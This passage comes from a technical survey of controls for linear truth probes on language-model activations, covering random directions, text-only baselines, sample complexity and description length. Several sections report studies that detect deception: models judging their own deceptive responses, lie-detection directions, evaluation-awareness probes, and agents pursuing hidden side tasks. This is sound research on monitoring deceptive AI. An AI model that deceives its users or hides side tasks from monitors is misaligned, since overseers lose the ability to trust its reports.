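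Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of his city statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations over the final full stop at layer 14. The probes detected the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for this combination. Marks also subtracted the plain statements' average activation from the activation of each plain statement, and did the same for the negated ones. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR.

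The truth of plain and negated city statements is the XOR of two features, naming the city's actual country and containing "not". If a model makes the XOR of most pairs of features linearly decodable, a linear probe can succeed on both plain and negated statements even if the model doesn't compute truth for any purpose. The probe may be detecting one of many feature combinations that arise as a side effect.

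To test whether such combinations arise by chance in any large network, Marks reset the model by shuffling the values within each of its weight matrices. This destroys what the model learned but keeps some statistical properties of its weights. On the reset network, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they did no better than 75% on the XOR. A probe can reach 75% by checking whether a statement has at least one of the two features, because that matches the XOR in three of the four cases. Linear probes could not detect the truth of the statements either, which agrees with Bao and colleagues' result on a different model and topic.

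Random layers can in principle make an XOR accessible to a linear probe, but these layers did not do so with the data Marks used. Fabien Roger found a possible reason by passing artificial vectors through ten random layers. The XOR of two features became linearly decodable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Roger noted that language models often represent features redundantly, though perhaps not with enough copies for this to happen.

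A commenter questioned some of the reset network's accuracies, which were well below 50%. Marks traced them to the random split into training and test sets. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true. If four true ones and two false ones go into the training set, a probe may associate India with "true", but most of the remaining statements about India are false. The probe can therefore score below chance on them because of the split rather than the network.

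The debate did not settle how training makes the XOR decodable. One commenter suggested that interference could explain it. If the model encodes "not" slightly differently depending on whether "Alice" is present, a probe can detect the combination from that difference. Another objected that a reset network is a poor test of whether the XOR is incidental. They argued that training favours representations that make many properties easy to extract, including some the model never uses, and that a random network has no such representation.

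The effect may also be less general than Marks's experiments suggested. One commenter tried the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on another model and got at most 75% accuracy, compared with over 90% on each feature separately, but called the result preliminary. Another reported that accuracy on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

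Comparing the trained network with the reset network therefore shows what training adds beyond the architecture and the probe. The model may have learned to compute the probed property, or the property may have become decodable as a by-product of learning something else, and this comparison can't distinguish the two.

### Why a random direction can classify

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. For a baseline, researchers draw the weights at random and scale the vector to length 1. They rank the same statements by their projections onto this direction and compute the AUROC with the true labels. The random weights aren't trained, so the baseline can't have memorised or learned the task.

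Burns and colleagues introduced truth probes in 2022 with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels. CCS presents each question with the answers "Yes" and "No" and looks for a probe that gives the two versions opposite truth values. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger tested CCS on GPT-J and on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. He found that before any training, when their weights were still random, CCS probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

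Random probes score well partly because of how accuracy is calculated. CCS does not identify which of its two groups is the true one, so researchers swap all predictions when accuracy is below 50%, and a random probe with 30% accuracy counts as having 70%. But swapping would add little if the activations did not separate the groups along many directions, because random probes would then stay close to 50%. Roger recommended comparing CCS with random probes rather than with 50%. One of the method's authors replied that an increase from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

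Random directions can score high when a few principal components account for most of the variance in the activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A random direction includes a little of every component, and on average each component contributes to the variance along that direction in proportion to its own variance. Suppose one component accounts for 90% of the total variance and tracks text length, and length alone separates true from false texts with an AUROC of 0.8. Most random directions then mainly measure length, so many will score close to 0.8, or close to 0.2 if they point the other way.

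*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives a rough formula for the average effect. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and tr(Σ) the total variance within the classes, summed over all dimensions. Along a random direction, the expected squared distance between the class averages is |δ|² divided by the number of dimensions, and the expected variance is tr(Σ) divided by the same number. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

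d′² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here d′ is the separation of the classes in standard deviations, taken as positive whichever way the direction points, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicted a mean AUROC of 0.570, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 6% of the total variance. The observed mean was 0.599. But this ratio varied across models by a factor of 8.2 while the AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605, so the formula gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

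If the sign of each random direction is kept, the average AUROC must be 0.5, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. An average near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that individual random directions fail, so researchers need to report the spread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used ten random directions at each layer of six models to distinguish honesty-test prompts from ordinary conversations. The scores stayed in a narrow range around 0.5, while trained probes reached 0.7 or more. How strict the control is thus depends on the model and the data.

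### Many directions for the same signal

Roger also tested whether CCS finds the only direction that separates true from false. He ran it repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. With all datasets combined, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after he removed the first direction.

Removing the difference between the average activations of true and false statements had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to about 50% for both CCS and supervised probes. These results are compatible. Suppose 20 coordinates each hold the same truth value with some noise. Each coordinate is a good probe and is perpendicular to the other 19, so removing one leaves the rest. The difference between the averages has a nonzero component in all 20 coordinates, so removing that single direction makes the averages equal in every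 coordinate. No linear score then differs on average between true and false statements.

A successful probe's weights therefore do not identify a unique truth direction. Roger took the 20 directions as a sign that the activations contain many truth-like features. The author who replied to him pointed out that the directions might all sort the statements into the same two groups, in which case he would consider them roughly equivalent.

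### Random directions in tests for deception

A comparison with random directions changed the conclusion of *Confidently Deceptive*, a 2026 study by Asad, Obadinma and colleagues. They showed Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B the models' own earlier responses and asked whether each was deceptive. They then trained linear probes on the activation just before the model's verdict to predict whether another language model had labelled the response deceptive. In cross-validation, they kept all responses to a scenario together in either the training set or the test set, so that similar cases would not appear in both.

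The probes reached AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, above the 95th percentile of both controls, which was 0.53 to 0.54 with shuffled labels and 0.75 to 0.87 for 100 random directions. The probes therefore detected more than an arbitrary direction would. Random directions scored higher than probes with shuffled labels because they can still benefit from a dominant component that tracks some property of deceptive responses.

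Asad and colleagues then applied the same probes to activations recorded while the models wrote the responses, averaged over each response. In pairs of responses to the same scenario, one deceptive and one not, the probes trained without the models' reasoning scored the deceptive response higher 66% to 69% of the time. These rates are above the 50% expected by chance but below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 73% on Qwen and 82% on GPT-OSS.

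Asad and colleagues found that a few components dominate these averaged activations and that the largest tracks response length. They therefore do not claim that the models represent their responses as deceptive while writing them. They suggest that a more decisive test would draw the random directions after whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that all components have the same variance.

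Other studies compare a probe with the distribution of scores from random directions. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a direction for detecting lies passes only if its AUROC is at least 0.01 above the 97.5th percentile of the AUROCs of 1,000 random directions on the same examples.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) applies a similar test to probes for conflicts between a prompt and a model's memorised facts. When the study moved probes from one dataset to another, the AUROC was as low as 0.18 at one layer and high at others, but many of these scores were within the range of random directions. Two layers with high scores exceeded the range for shuffled labels but not the range for random directions. Because the study tested 21 layers, it corrected for the chance that one would score well by luck. The correction multiplies each p-value by 21. With only 100 label shuffles,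 the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, or about 0.21 after correction, which is too large to be significant, so the study used 2,000 random directions.

How researchers draw random directions also matters. *SteerCheck* (2026), which is about directions added to activations to change a model's output, draws random directions in three ways. Isotropic directions treat all dimensions alike. A second kind comes only from the eight largest principal components, where the activations vary most. The third kind, sign-randomised directions, comes from pairs of contrasting examples. Researchers take the difference between the two activations in each pair, reverse the sign of a random selection of these differences, and average them all.

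For pairs of true and false statements, a sign-randomised direction is the one mass-mean probing would produce if the labels were swapped in some randomly chosen pairs. It uses the same statements and method as the real probe, so it is a closer comparison than an isotropic direction. But if most pairs happen to keep their correct labels, it can point in nearly the same direction as the real probe. *SteerCheck* notes this overlap and cautions that it does not by itself make the comparison invalid.

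### Classifiers that read only the text

A text-only classifier gets the same training statements and labels as the probe but no activations. *How High Is 0.6?*, by Pranjal Garg, published in October 2026, calls this classifier's score the floor. Garg represented each statement by its single words, pairs of neighbouring words and sequences of two to four characters. He trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on these features and kept the one that scored best on held-out training statements.

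When Garg trained and tested a text-only classifier on the same dataset, it scored near chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, including 0.46 on city statements. On number comparisons it scored 0.97 to 0.99, because the answer can be predicted from the wording. For example, a statement that puts a large number before "is larger than" is usually true. A probe's high accuracy within the number-comparison datasets is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the text.

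Garg also compared text-only classifiers with published mass-mean probes on new datasets. These were the accuracies:

| Training statements | Test statements | Text only | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
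| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The wording of number comparisons doesn't help to judge translations, so the first two rows are strong evidence that the probes detected something that came from the language models.

The floor of 0.35 is below chance because the selected classifier had memorised some pairs of city and country from the plain statements. Each negated city statement repeats a plain one with "not" inserted and the opposite label, so the classifier got the negations of those pairs wrong. A linear classifier on the same features, which had memorised almost nothing, scored 0.47. Bao and colleagues' negation test also used the same facts in training and testing, so memorised pairs could have lowered their scores in the same way.

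The probe on Llama-2-70B scored 0.37 on the negated city statements, close to the text classifier's score. But the two may have failed for different reasons, since the probe may have learned to detect whether a statement names the city's actual country. Similar scores do not show that a probe and a text classifier use the same cues.

To put scores from different datasets on one scale, Garg calculates how much of the possible improvement over the text a probe achieves:

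U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, which he sets to 1 for truth. For the transfer from numbers to translations, U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.94. He does not calculate U when the floor is well below chance, because the classifier's reversed cues would then inflate U.

Comparing probes with classifiers that use only the input weakens some other well-known claims. Probes on a Llama-2 chat model had predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier trained on the words of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. In Othello, a classifier that used only who had placed each disc, ignoring flips, predicted the board with an accuracy of 0.80. This was better than the linear probe for black and white discs, which scored 0.74, but worse than the one for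 "mine" and "yours", which scored 0.99.

A low score from text-only classifiers shows only that those classifiers could not learn the task from the text features they were given. A better classifier might find cues that they missed. A second language model fine-tuned on the statements would score high, but because it could draw on facts learned in pretraining, its score would no longer measure how much the wording reveals.

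### Conditional probing

Subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score can be misleading, because the text features and the activations may help with different statements. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead measure what the activations add when the probe already has the baseline features. With B for the baseline, A for the activation and V for the permitted type of probe, the added usable information is

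I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A)

Researchers estimate the two terms on the right, which are average errors in bits, by training two probes. One receives the baseline features followed by zeros, and the other receives the same features followed by the activation. The zeros keep the inputs the same length, so the second probe is no larger than the first.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the activation's score estimates I_V(A → Y) − I_V(B → Y), which is different from the conditional measure. Suppose half the statements in a balanced dataset contain a word that gives away the answer, and the activation reveals the answer only for the other half. The baseline and the activation each provide half a bit, so their difference is zero. A probe given both can judge every statement, so the conditional measure correctly gives half a bit.

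Like usable information in general, the measure is useful only with a restricted type of probe. With unlimited probes and data, the activation would add nothing to a baseline that preserves the text.

Even a positive result doesn't show that the model represents truth. For example, the baseline might record whether a statement contains "not", while the activation records only whether the statement names the city's actual country. If plain and negated statements are equally common, and half of each are true, neither feature predicts truth by itself. An MLP probe given both could compute whether the statement is true, and the conditional measure would attribute a full bit to the activation, although a linear probe would gain nothing from it.

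The amount of information in the data affects the measure too. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and probed them for the total weight of the evidence. When he changed the data so that the results revealed less about how much the studies differed, the gain in R² from adding activations to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still provided about 95% of what was available, so the drop is not evidence that the representation got worse.

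### The explanation each control excludes

The table covers cases where the real probe scores high and the control scores low. For conditional probing, the second condition is instead that the added information is clearly positive.

| Control | Explanation it counts against | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | The probe learned only how common each label is | The probe learned word patterns from the activations |
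| Untrained network | The probe can do the task from any encoding of the text by this architecture | The probe compares facts that the trained model recalls |
| Random directions | Almost any direction separates the classes, for instance because they differ in length | The probe detects a less dominant property that correlates with truth |
| Text-only classifier | Simple word patterns carry over from training to test statements | The probe uses more complex cues in the text |
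| Conditional probing | The activation only repeats what the baseline features provide | The probe combines the baseline and the activation by itself |

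## How many labelled statements a truth probe needs

If a probe trained on twenty labelled statements classifies new ones accurately, the activations probably already separated true statements from false ones, and the probe only had to find the boundary. Twenty examples give it little chance to learn a complicated task by itself. Arbitrary labels have no such boundary, so a probe has to learn them one by one.

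When cities are labelled at random, a probe that perfectly memorises the label of each city in its training set still has to guess the rest. Tested on statements about 750 cities, it scores 55% after training on 75 of them and needs 675 to reach 95%. A probe that reaches 95% on truth after training on 20 cities cannot be relying on this kind of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's finding that smaller training sets raised selectivity is consistent with this.

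### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a probe's error on unseen examples against the number of examples it trained on. The error also depends on which examples are drawn, so researchers average it over several random training sets of each size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that several familiar measures come from this curve. Ordinary test error is its height at one training size, and mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data. The area under the curve is the length of the online code, a form of description length.

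They proposed to fix the error instead of the training size. For a tolerance ε, the sample complexity is the smallest number of examples at which the expected error L(n) is low enough:

sample complexity = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

If no training size in the dataset meets the target, the probe needs more labelled statements than the dataset contains. The target can also be an accuracy, such as 95%.

Whitney and colleagues applied this to part-of-speech tagging with ELMo. Errors here are average log losses in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

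| ELMo layer | Error with 461 examples | Error with 474,838 examples | Examples needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input word vectors | 0.75 | 0.17 | more than 474,838 |
| First | 0.74 | 0.08 | 237,967 |
| Second | 0.87 | 0.09 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, the input vectors look better than the second layer, but with the full dataset they are clearly worse. Comparing layers at a single training size can therefore give an answer that more data would reverse.

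They use an invented example to show that fast learning is not always good. The label is 1 if an odd number of bits in a secret subset of a bit string are 1. One representation is the label itself with random errors, say in 10% of cases. A probe trained on it reaches 90% accuracy almost immediately and never improves. The other representation is the raw bit string, from which an algorithm can work out the secret subset once it has about as many independent examples as there are bits. Until then its accuracy is little better than chance, and afterwards it is perfect. A property that merely correlates with truth behaves like the noisy label, so the accuracy at which a learning curve flattens matters as much as how soon it flattens. The number of labelled examples needed also depends on the probe, since a linear probe would never learn the odd-or-even rule from the raw bits.

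### Wide margins

A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B may not need thousands of examples to learn something general, even though it can fit practically any labelling of 1,500 statements. The perceptron, a 1958 algorithm for training linear classifiers, shows why.

Code true as y = +1 and false as y = −1. The perceptron starts with all weights w at zero and takes the statements one at a time. When it misclassifies an activation a, it adds y·a to w, and otherwise it leaves w alone. Now let R be the length of the longest activation vector, and suppose that some direction v of length 1 separates the classes with margin γ, which means that y(v · a) is at least γ for every statement. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof of a bound that Novikoff found in 1962:

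1. Each mistake raises v · w by at least γ, so after M mistakes v · w ≥ Mγ.
2. Each mistake raises the squared length of w by at most R², because the squared length changes by 2y(w · a) + |a|², and y(w · a) is zero or negative when the classification is wrong. So |w| ≤ R√M.
3. Since v has length 1, v · w cannot exceed |w|. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, and

M ≤ (R/γ)²

The limit on a perceptron's mistakes does not depend on the number of dimensions, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out. If the longest activation is twice the margin, the perceptron makes at most four mistakes however many weights it has, so it gets at least 36 of 40 statements right in its first run through them.

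The same formula gives a much larger bound for arbitrary labels. If p activations have equal length R and are all perpendicular to one another, a hyperplane can fit every labelling of them, but the widest margin is only R/√p, or about R/39 for 1,500 statements. The bound is then p mistakes, one for each statement. Earlier statements don't help the perceptron classify the next one, because its weights are a sum of earlier activations, which are all perpendicular to the next. Its score for the next statement is therefore zero, and it can only guess. A probe may thus fit truth labels and random labels equally well in training and still need far fewer examples to learn truth.

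Real activations often share a large common component, which increases R without helping to separate true statements from false ones. If that component has length 10, the rest of each activation has length 2, and the margin is 1, the bound is 104 mistakes. Removing the common component lowers it to 4. Subtracting the average activation does this without requiring labels, and Poulis and colleagues do it before training their truth probes.

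The bound explains why small training sets can work, but it is a poor guide to how small they can be. It limits the number of mistakes the perceptron makes during training, and a guarantee about new statements requires more training data. A result in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) guarantees with 95% confidence that the perceptron's error rate is below 10% after training on about 290 statements, if R = 2 and γ = 1. Probes often do better than such guarantees, so researchers have to run experiments to find how many statements a probe needs.

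### Ten statements from each of 41 datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether one hyperplane could separate correct from incorrect text across many tasks. They trained linear probes on LLaMA2-7b-chat with 41 datasets from 14 tasks, such as reading comprehension and fact checking, and evaluated them on eight datasets from three other tasks. Average accuracy on the new tasks was about 70% with up to 800 training examples per dataset, and it was comparable with 10 per dataset.

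Ten examples per dataset makes 410 in all, compared with up to 32,800 in the full training set. But the method used more than 410 labels. The probes read the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and Liu and colleagues chose these heads by their accuracy on 100 further labelled examples from each dataset. They tuned two other settings on more labelled data. A count of training examples leaves out the labels used to choose a layer or a penalty.

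The variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Accuracy on new tasks generally rose as the researchers added training tasks. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions and 54% on the eight other datasets. Training on more TruthfulQA questions would probably not have closed this gap, because the probe had already learned a rule that worked on those questions.

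The plateau at 70% also raises doubt about what the probes learned so quickly. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same data gave 78% on the new tasks, so the probes missed something that could be learned from that data. Ten examples per dataset may be enough to find a feature only loosely connected to truth, like the noisy label in the example with bits.

### Twenty questions or fewer

Some methods need much less data because they have fewer parameters to fit. *CHAIR* (Sun, 2025) trains a classifier with seven parameters. For each candidate answer to a question, Sun computed the log probability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct would assign to it if the model ended at each layer in turn. Logistic regression then classifies the answer using six statistics of these log probabilities, including their maximum and their slope across the layers. The classifier's inputs are therefore derived from the activations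 rather than being the activations themselves.

Sun trained the classifier on 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20 TruthfulQA questions, with 50 random draws of each size, and measured how often a truthful answer ranked first on the remaining questions. The model's ordinary scores rank a truthful answer first for 41% of questions. With very few training questions, many classifiers improved on that, but a sizeable group did much worse because they learned a bad rule from their training questions. With 15 or 20 questions, the median gain was about 6 points, and at least three quarters of the draws improved the result.

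Fifteen questions provide many more than 15 labels, since each comes with several true and several false answers. But some samples still misled the classifier, even though it had only seven parameters. These failures showed up only over 50 draws, so a single successful run with five examples would have been weak evidence.

A second method trains no weights. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the MLP blocks inside a language model, each of which adds together thousands of fixed vectors in proportions that depend on the text. They ran each multiple-choice question through the model once per candidate answer and recorded these proportions at the last token. Some vectors get their highest or lowest proportion when the answer is correct. The method picks the vectors that do this most reliably on 30 labelled questions, then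 combines their votes to answer new ones. It beat earlier methods that also train no classifier.

Thirty questions are too few to show which vectors track correctness, because a model has so many vectors. If a model had 350,000 vectors, all unrelated to truth, about 57 of them would still pick the right answer on at least 25 of 30 two-option questions by luck. A vote among those 57 would do no better than guessing on new questions, so the evidence that some vectors do track correctness is that the vote succeeds there. A larger analysis supports this, since some vectors were right about 35% of the time on at least a thousand science questions with eight options each, where guessing gives 12.5%.

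Comparing answers within each question also reduces the number of labels needed. On one two-option dataset, the best vector's values for true and false answers overlapped heavily when pooled over all questions, although their order within a question was consistent. A probe that classifies statements one at a time has to learn to ignore such differences between questions, or find a threshold that works despite them.

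### Curves from 2026

Recent measurements disagree about how soon more data stops helping. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a learning curve for a linear probe that detects hallucinated words in a model's answers about images:

| Labelled tokens per class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.936 |
| 100 | 0.943 |
| 200 | 0.944 |
| 500 | 0.956 |

Probes trained on 100 labelled statements did nearly as well as those trained on 1,000. The gain from 50 to 500 statements was smaller than the standard deviation across runs and subsets of the data, which was almost 0.03 at every training set size.

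Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, trained a logistic regression probe with 49,164 inputs on 400 labelled answers, about 123 inputs for every answer. On HaluBench, a dataset of answers to questions from several fields, it reached an AUROC of 0.915. On RAGTruth, where the model answers from supplied documents, none of the 22 methods they compared did significantly better than chance with a training set of the same size. Four hundred labels can therefore be enough for one task and not for another, but this result doesn't show whether the activations lack the relevant information on RAGTruth or the probes needed more examples to find it.

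Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection kept improving with more training data at a far larger scale. They trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts from their collection of falsehoods, always with equal numbers from each of its 28 families, and tested them on agents with hidden side tasks. Both this study and the 2024 one kept the variety of sources fixed and changed only the number of examples. But the test here was further from the training data, and some of the probes were much larger than a linear one, which may explain why the results differ. A probe may need only a few examples to find a direction that works roughly, but very many to separate that direction from everything else that varies in long transcripts.

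More training data may also widen the performance gap between probes of different capacity, so Aiersilan's near tie between linear and MLP probes at 280 training examples might not hold at 10,000.

### Steep curves without truth

A probe can learn a shortcut as fast as it learns truth, or faster. The perceptron bound depends only on the margin, and properties such as the length or style of a text can have very wide margins. A learning curve on plain city statements would not show that a probe had learned only to detect whether a statement names the city's actual country. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a related problem with spam detection. With 1 to 10 real spam messages, adding an equal number of synthetic ones from a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many made the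 probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the synthetic messages.

The training method can also explain part of a steep curve. Mass-mean probing uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as its direction, which works well if the activations vary by about the same amount in every direction. Suppose they have 5,120 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the two averages lie 10 apart. Ten statements per class then give about 93% accuracy on new ones. But if one component, such as text length, varies far more than the others, a chance difference in length between the ten true and ten false statements can tilt the probe's direction towards length.

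In the experiments with 41 datasets, the mean-difference probe reached 70.5% accuracy on new tasks and logistic regression reached 69.2%. When the training data included examples from the test datasets, logistic regression reached 79.1% and the mean-difference probe 71.6%. The mean-difference probe's built-in assumption reduced the data it needed but limited what it could learn from more. Penalties on large weights involve a similar trade-off, because they favour rules with wide margins. Researchers can compare learning curves only if they train every probe in the same way.

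### Slow curves with truth

A slow curve, for its part, does not prove that truth is hard to read from the activations. The labels may be wrong. Mohri and Rostamizadeh extend the mistake bound to data that no hyperplane separates:

M ≤ (R/γ + √L)²

L is the total amount by which misfit statements fall short of the margin, in units of γ. A mislabelled statement exactly on the margin of the wrong class adds 2 to L. With R/γ = 5 and clean labels, the bound is 25 mistakes. Ten such mislabelled statements raise the bound to about 90.

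Truth probes have an extra source of noise because the labels record whether a statement is true, and the model may represent some facts incorrectly. If the model places a city in the wrong country, a probe that perfectly reads what the model represents as true will disagree with the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of this noise by using falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript, and they estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong.

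A concept may also need many examples because it covers many kinds of case. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) measures how many training examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual gain. The median was 22 for the concepts "high-stakes" and "harmful" and 164 for "instruction". The study found no property of the test activations that predicted this number better than knowing which concept it was. Truth applies to statements about geography, arithmetic and one's own actions, so a probe may improve slowly on a mixed dataset only because it needs some examples of each kind of statement.

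### Three curves side by side

The number of labelled statements a probe needs is most informative when two learning curves are compared. One curve uses the true labels. The other assigns each city a random label and uses test statements about cities from the training set. Both curves use the same layer, probe type, penalty and training sizes. If the probe reaches 90% accuracy after 30 statements with the true labels but needs hundreds with the random ones, it is not learning truth city by city.

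The third curve uses the true labels again, but with an untrained network. For facts about the world it will probably be flat, as Bao and colleagues' near-chance scores suggest, and we can learn little from a flat curve about how training arranged the information. The curve is more useful for statements that a probe could in principle judge from the text, such as number comparisons. If a probe needs 5,000 examples to reach 90% on the untrained network and 50 on the trained one, training has cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about a hundred. No study seems to have published this set of curves for truth.

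A study using plain and negated city statements could add a curve for a known rival to truth by relabelling each statement according to whether it names the city's actual country. The variances that Poulis and colleagues measured along the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B suggest that a probe should need fewer examples for the rival than for truth at layer 7, and more in the middle layers. If this pattern did not appear, the number of examples needed would be measuring something other than how prominently a layer represents truth.

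## Description length as a measure of how plainly truth is encoded

Two learning curves can cross, in which case neither is better overall. Description length summarises each curve as one number, the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This total reflects both how hard the probe is to find and the errors it makes, so memorising labels increases it.

### A sender and a receiver

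In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov explain the method with a message sent between two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the activations a_1, ..., a_n in the same order, but only Alice has the labels y_1, ..., y_n, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The researcher calculates how long the message would be without building it.

If Alice ignores the activations, she can give each of the K possible labels a code of equal length. This uniform code costs

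L_uniform = n · log₂ K

For true and false statements K is 2, so each label costs one bit.

A trained probe makes likely labels cheaper. If Alice and Bob both have the probe, an optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gives probability p. The total is

L_labels = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | a_i), summed over all n statements

A label takes about 0.01 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.99, one bit at 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The sum over all labels is, apart from the unit, the loss that logistic regression minimises, so a probe that predicts labels well also compresses them well.

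But Bob doesn't have the probe, and Alice needs the labels to train it. If the bits needed to send the probe didn't count, a linear probe with more weights than statements could fit random labels perfectly, and sending them would take almost no bits. At 16 bits each, sending the 5,120 weights of a linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B directly would take 81,920 bits, far more than the uniform code needs for the labels of any small dataset. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid this.

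### The variational code and the online code

The variational code sends the weights only as precisely as the task requires. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights. Alice then uses the labels to find another distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that need an exact value and wide for the rest. She draws a set of weights w from β, sends it, and encodes the labels with the resulting probe. The expected length is

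L_variational = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_w(y_i | a_i)]

where E averages over the weights drawn from β. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the cost of the probe and the other term is the cost of its errors. The random choices with which Alice draws w add nothing to the cost, because she can use them to carry other data that Bob recovers afterwards.

Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight whose distribution β equals the prior adds no bits to the probe's description length. A weight whose β is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 5.5 bits. A probe with thousands of weights can therefore have a short description if most of them stay close to the prior. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole hidden units, so they could also see from training how large a probe each task needed.

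The online code, or prequential code, never sends any weights. It works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, the training method, the random seed and a series of block boundaries t_1 < t_2 < ... < t_S = n.
2. Alice sends the first t_1 labels with the uniform code.
3. Both train a probe on these labels. Because they use the same data, method and seed, they get the same probe.
4. Alice encodes the next block of labels with this probe. Both then train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and they continue until Bob has every label.

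With p_j for the probe trained on the first t_j labels, the length is

L_online = t_1 · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_j(labels of block j + 1 | their activations), summed over j from 1 to S − 1

Here the probe adds to the description length through the extra bits Alice must send because it predicts poorly while it is still learning. The total is the area under the loss curve that Whitney and colleagues described. A researcher can calculate it with an ordinary probe, whereas the variational code requires a special probe and a different loss. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the idea to work by Dawid in 1984 and Rissanen in 1978.

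### Codes for real and random tags

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, in which every word type has one random tag. Their main probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds ELMo's input word vectors, and the code lengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits):

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, real / control | Online code, real / control |
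|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the online code for the random tags is more than five times as long. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is still longer. The layer 0 word vectors ignore context, so they don't distinguish the noun "love" from the verb, and the probe makes more errors on the real tags after training. But in the control, each new word adds several bits to the code, because its random tag can't be predicted from earlier words.

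The variational code also shrank the probe during training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had looked for a suitable size by hand. On layer 1 of the language model, the probe's two hidden layers ended up with 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov argue that description length makes such a search unnecessary. They tested MLP probes of ten sizes, none of them linear. On layer 0, eight of the ten were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the real tags was always shorter. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while the ranking by code length did not. However, code length was much less stable for the random tags. On layer 1, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits, while the code for the random tags ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits and was generally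 longer for smaller probes.

The control code, like control accuracy, depends on the representation. It more than doubles from layer 0 to layer 2, so subtracting the real code from it would rank layer 2 above layer 1, as selectivity does. Voita and Titov rank layers by the real code alone, which puts layer 1 first.

### Codes for untrained networks

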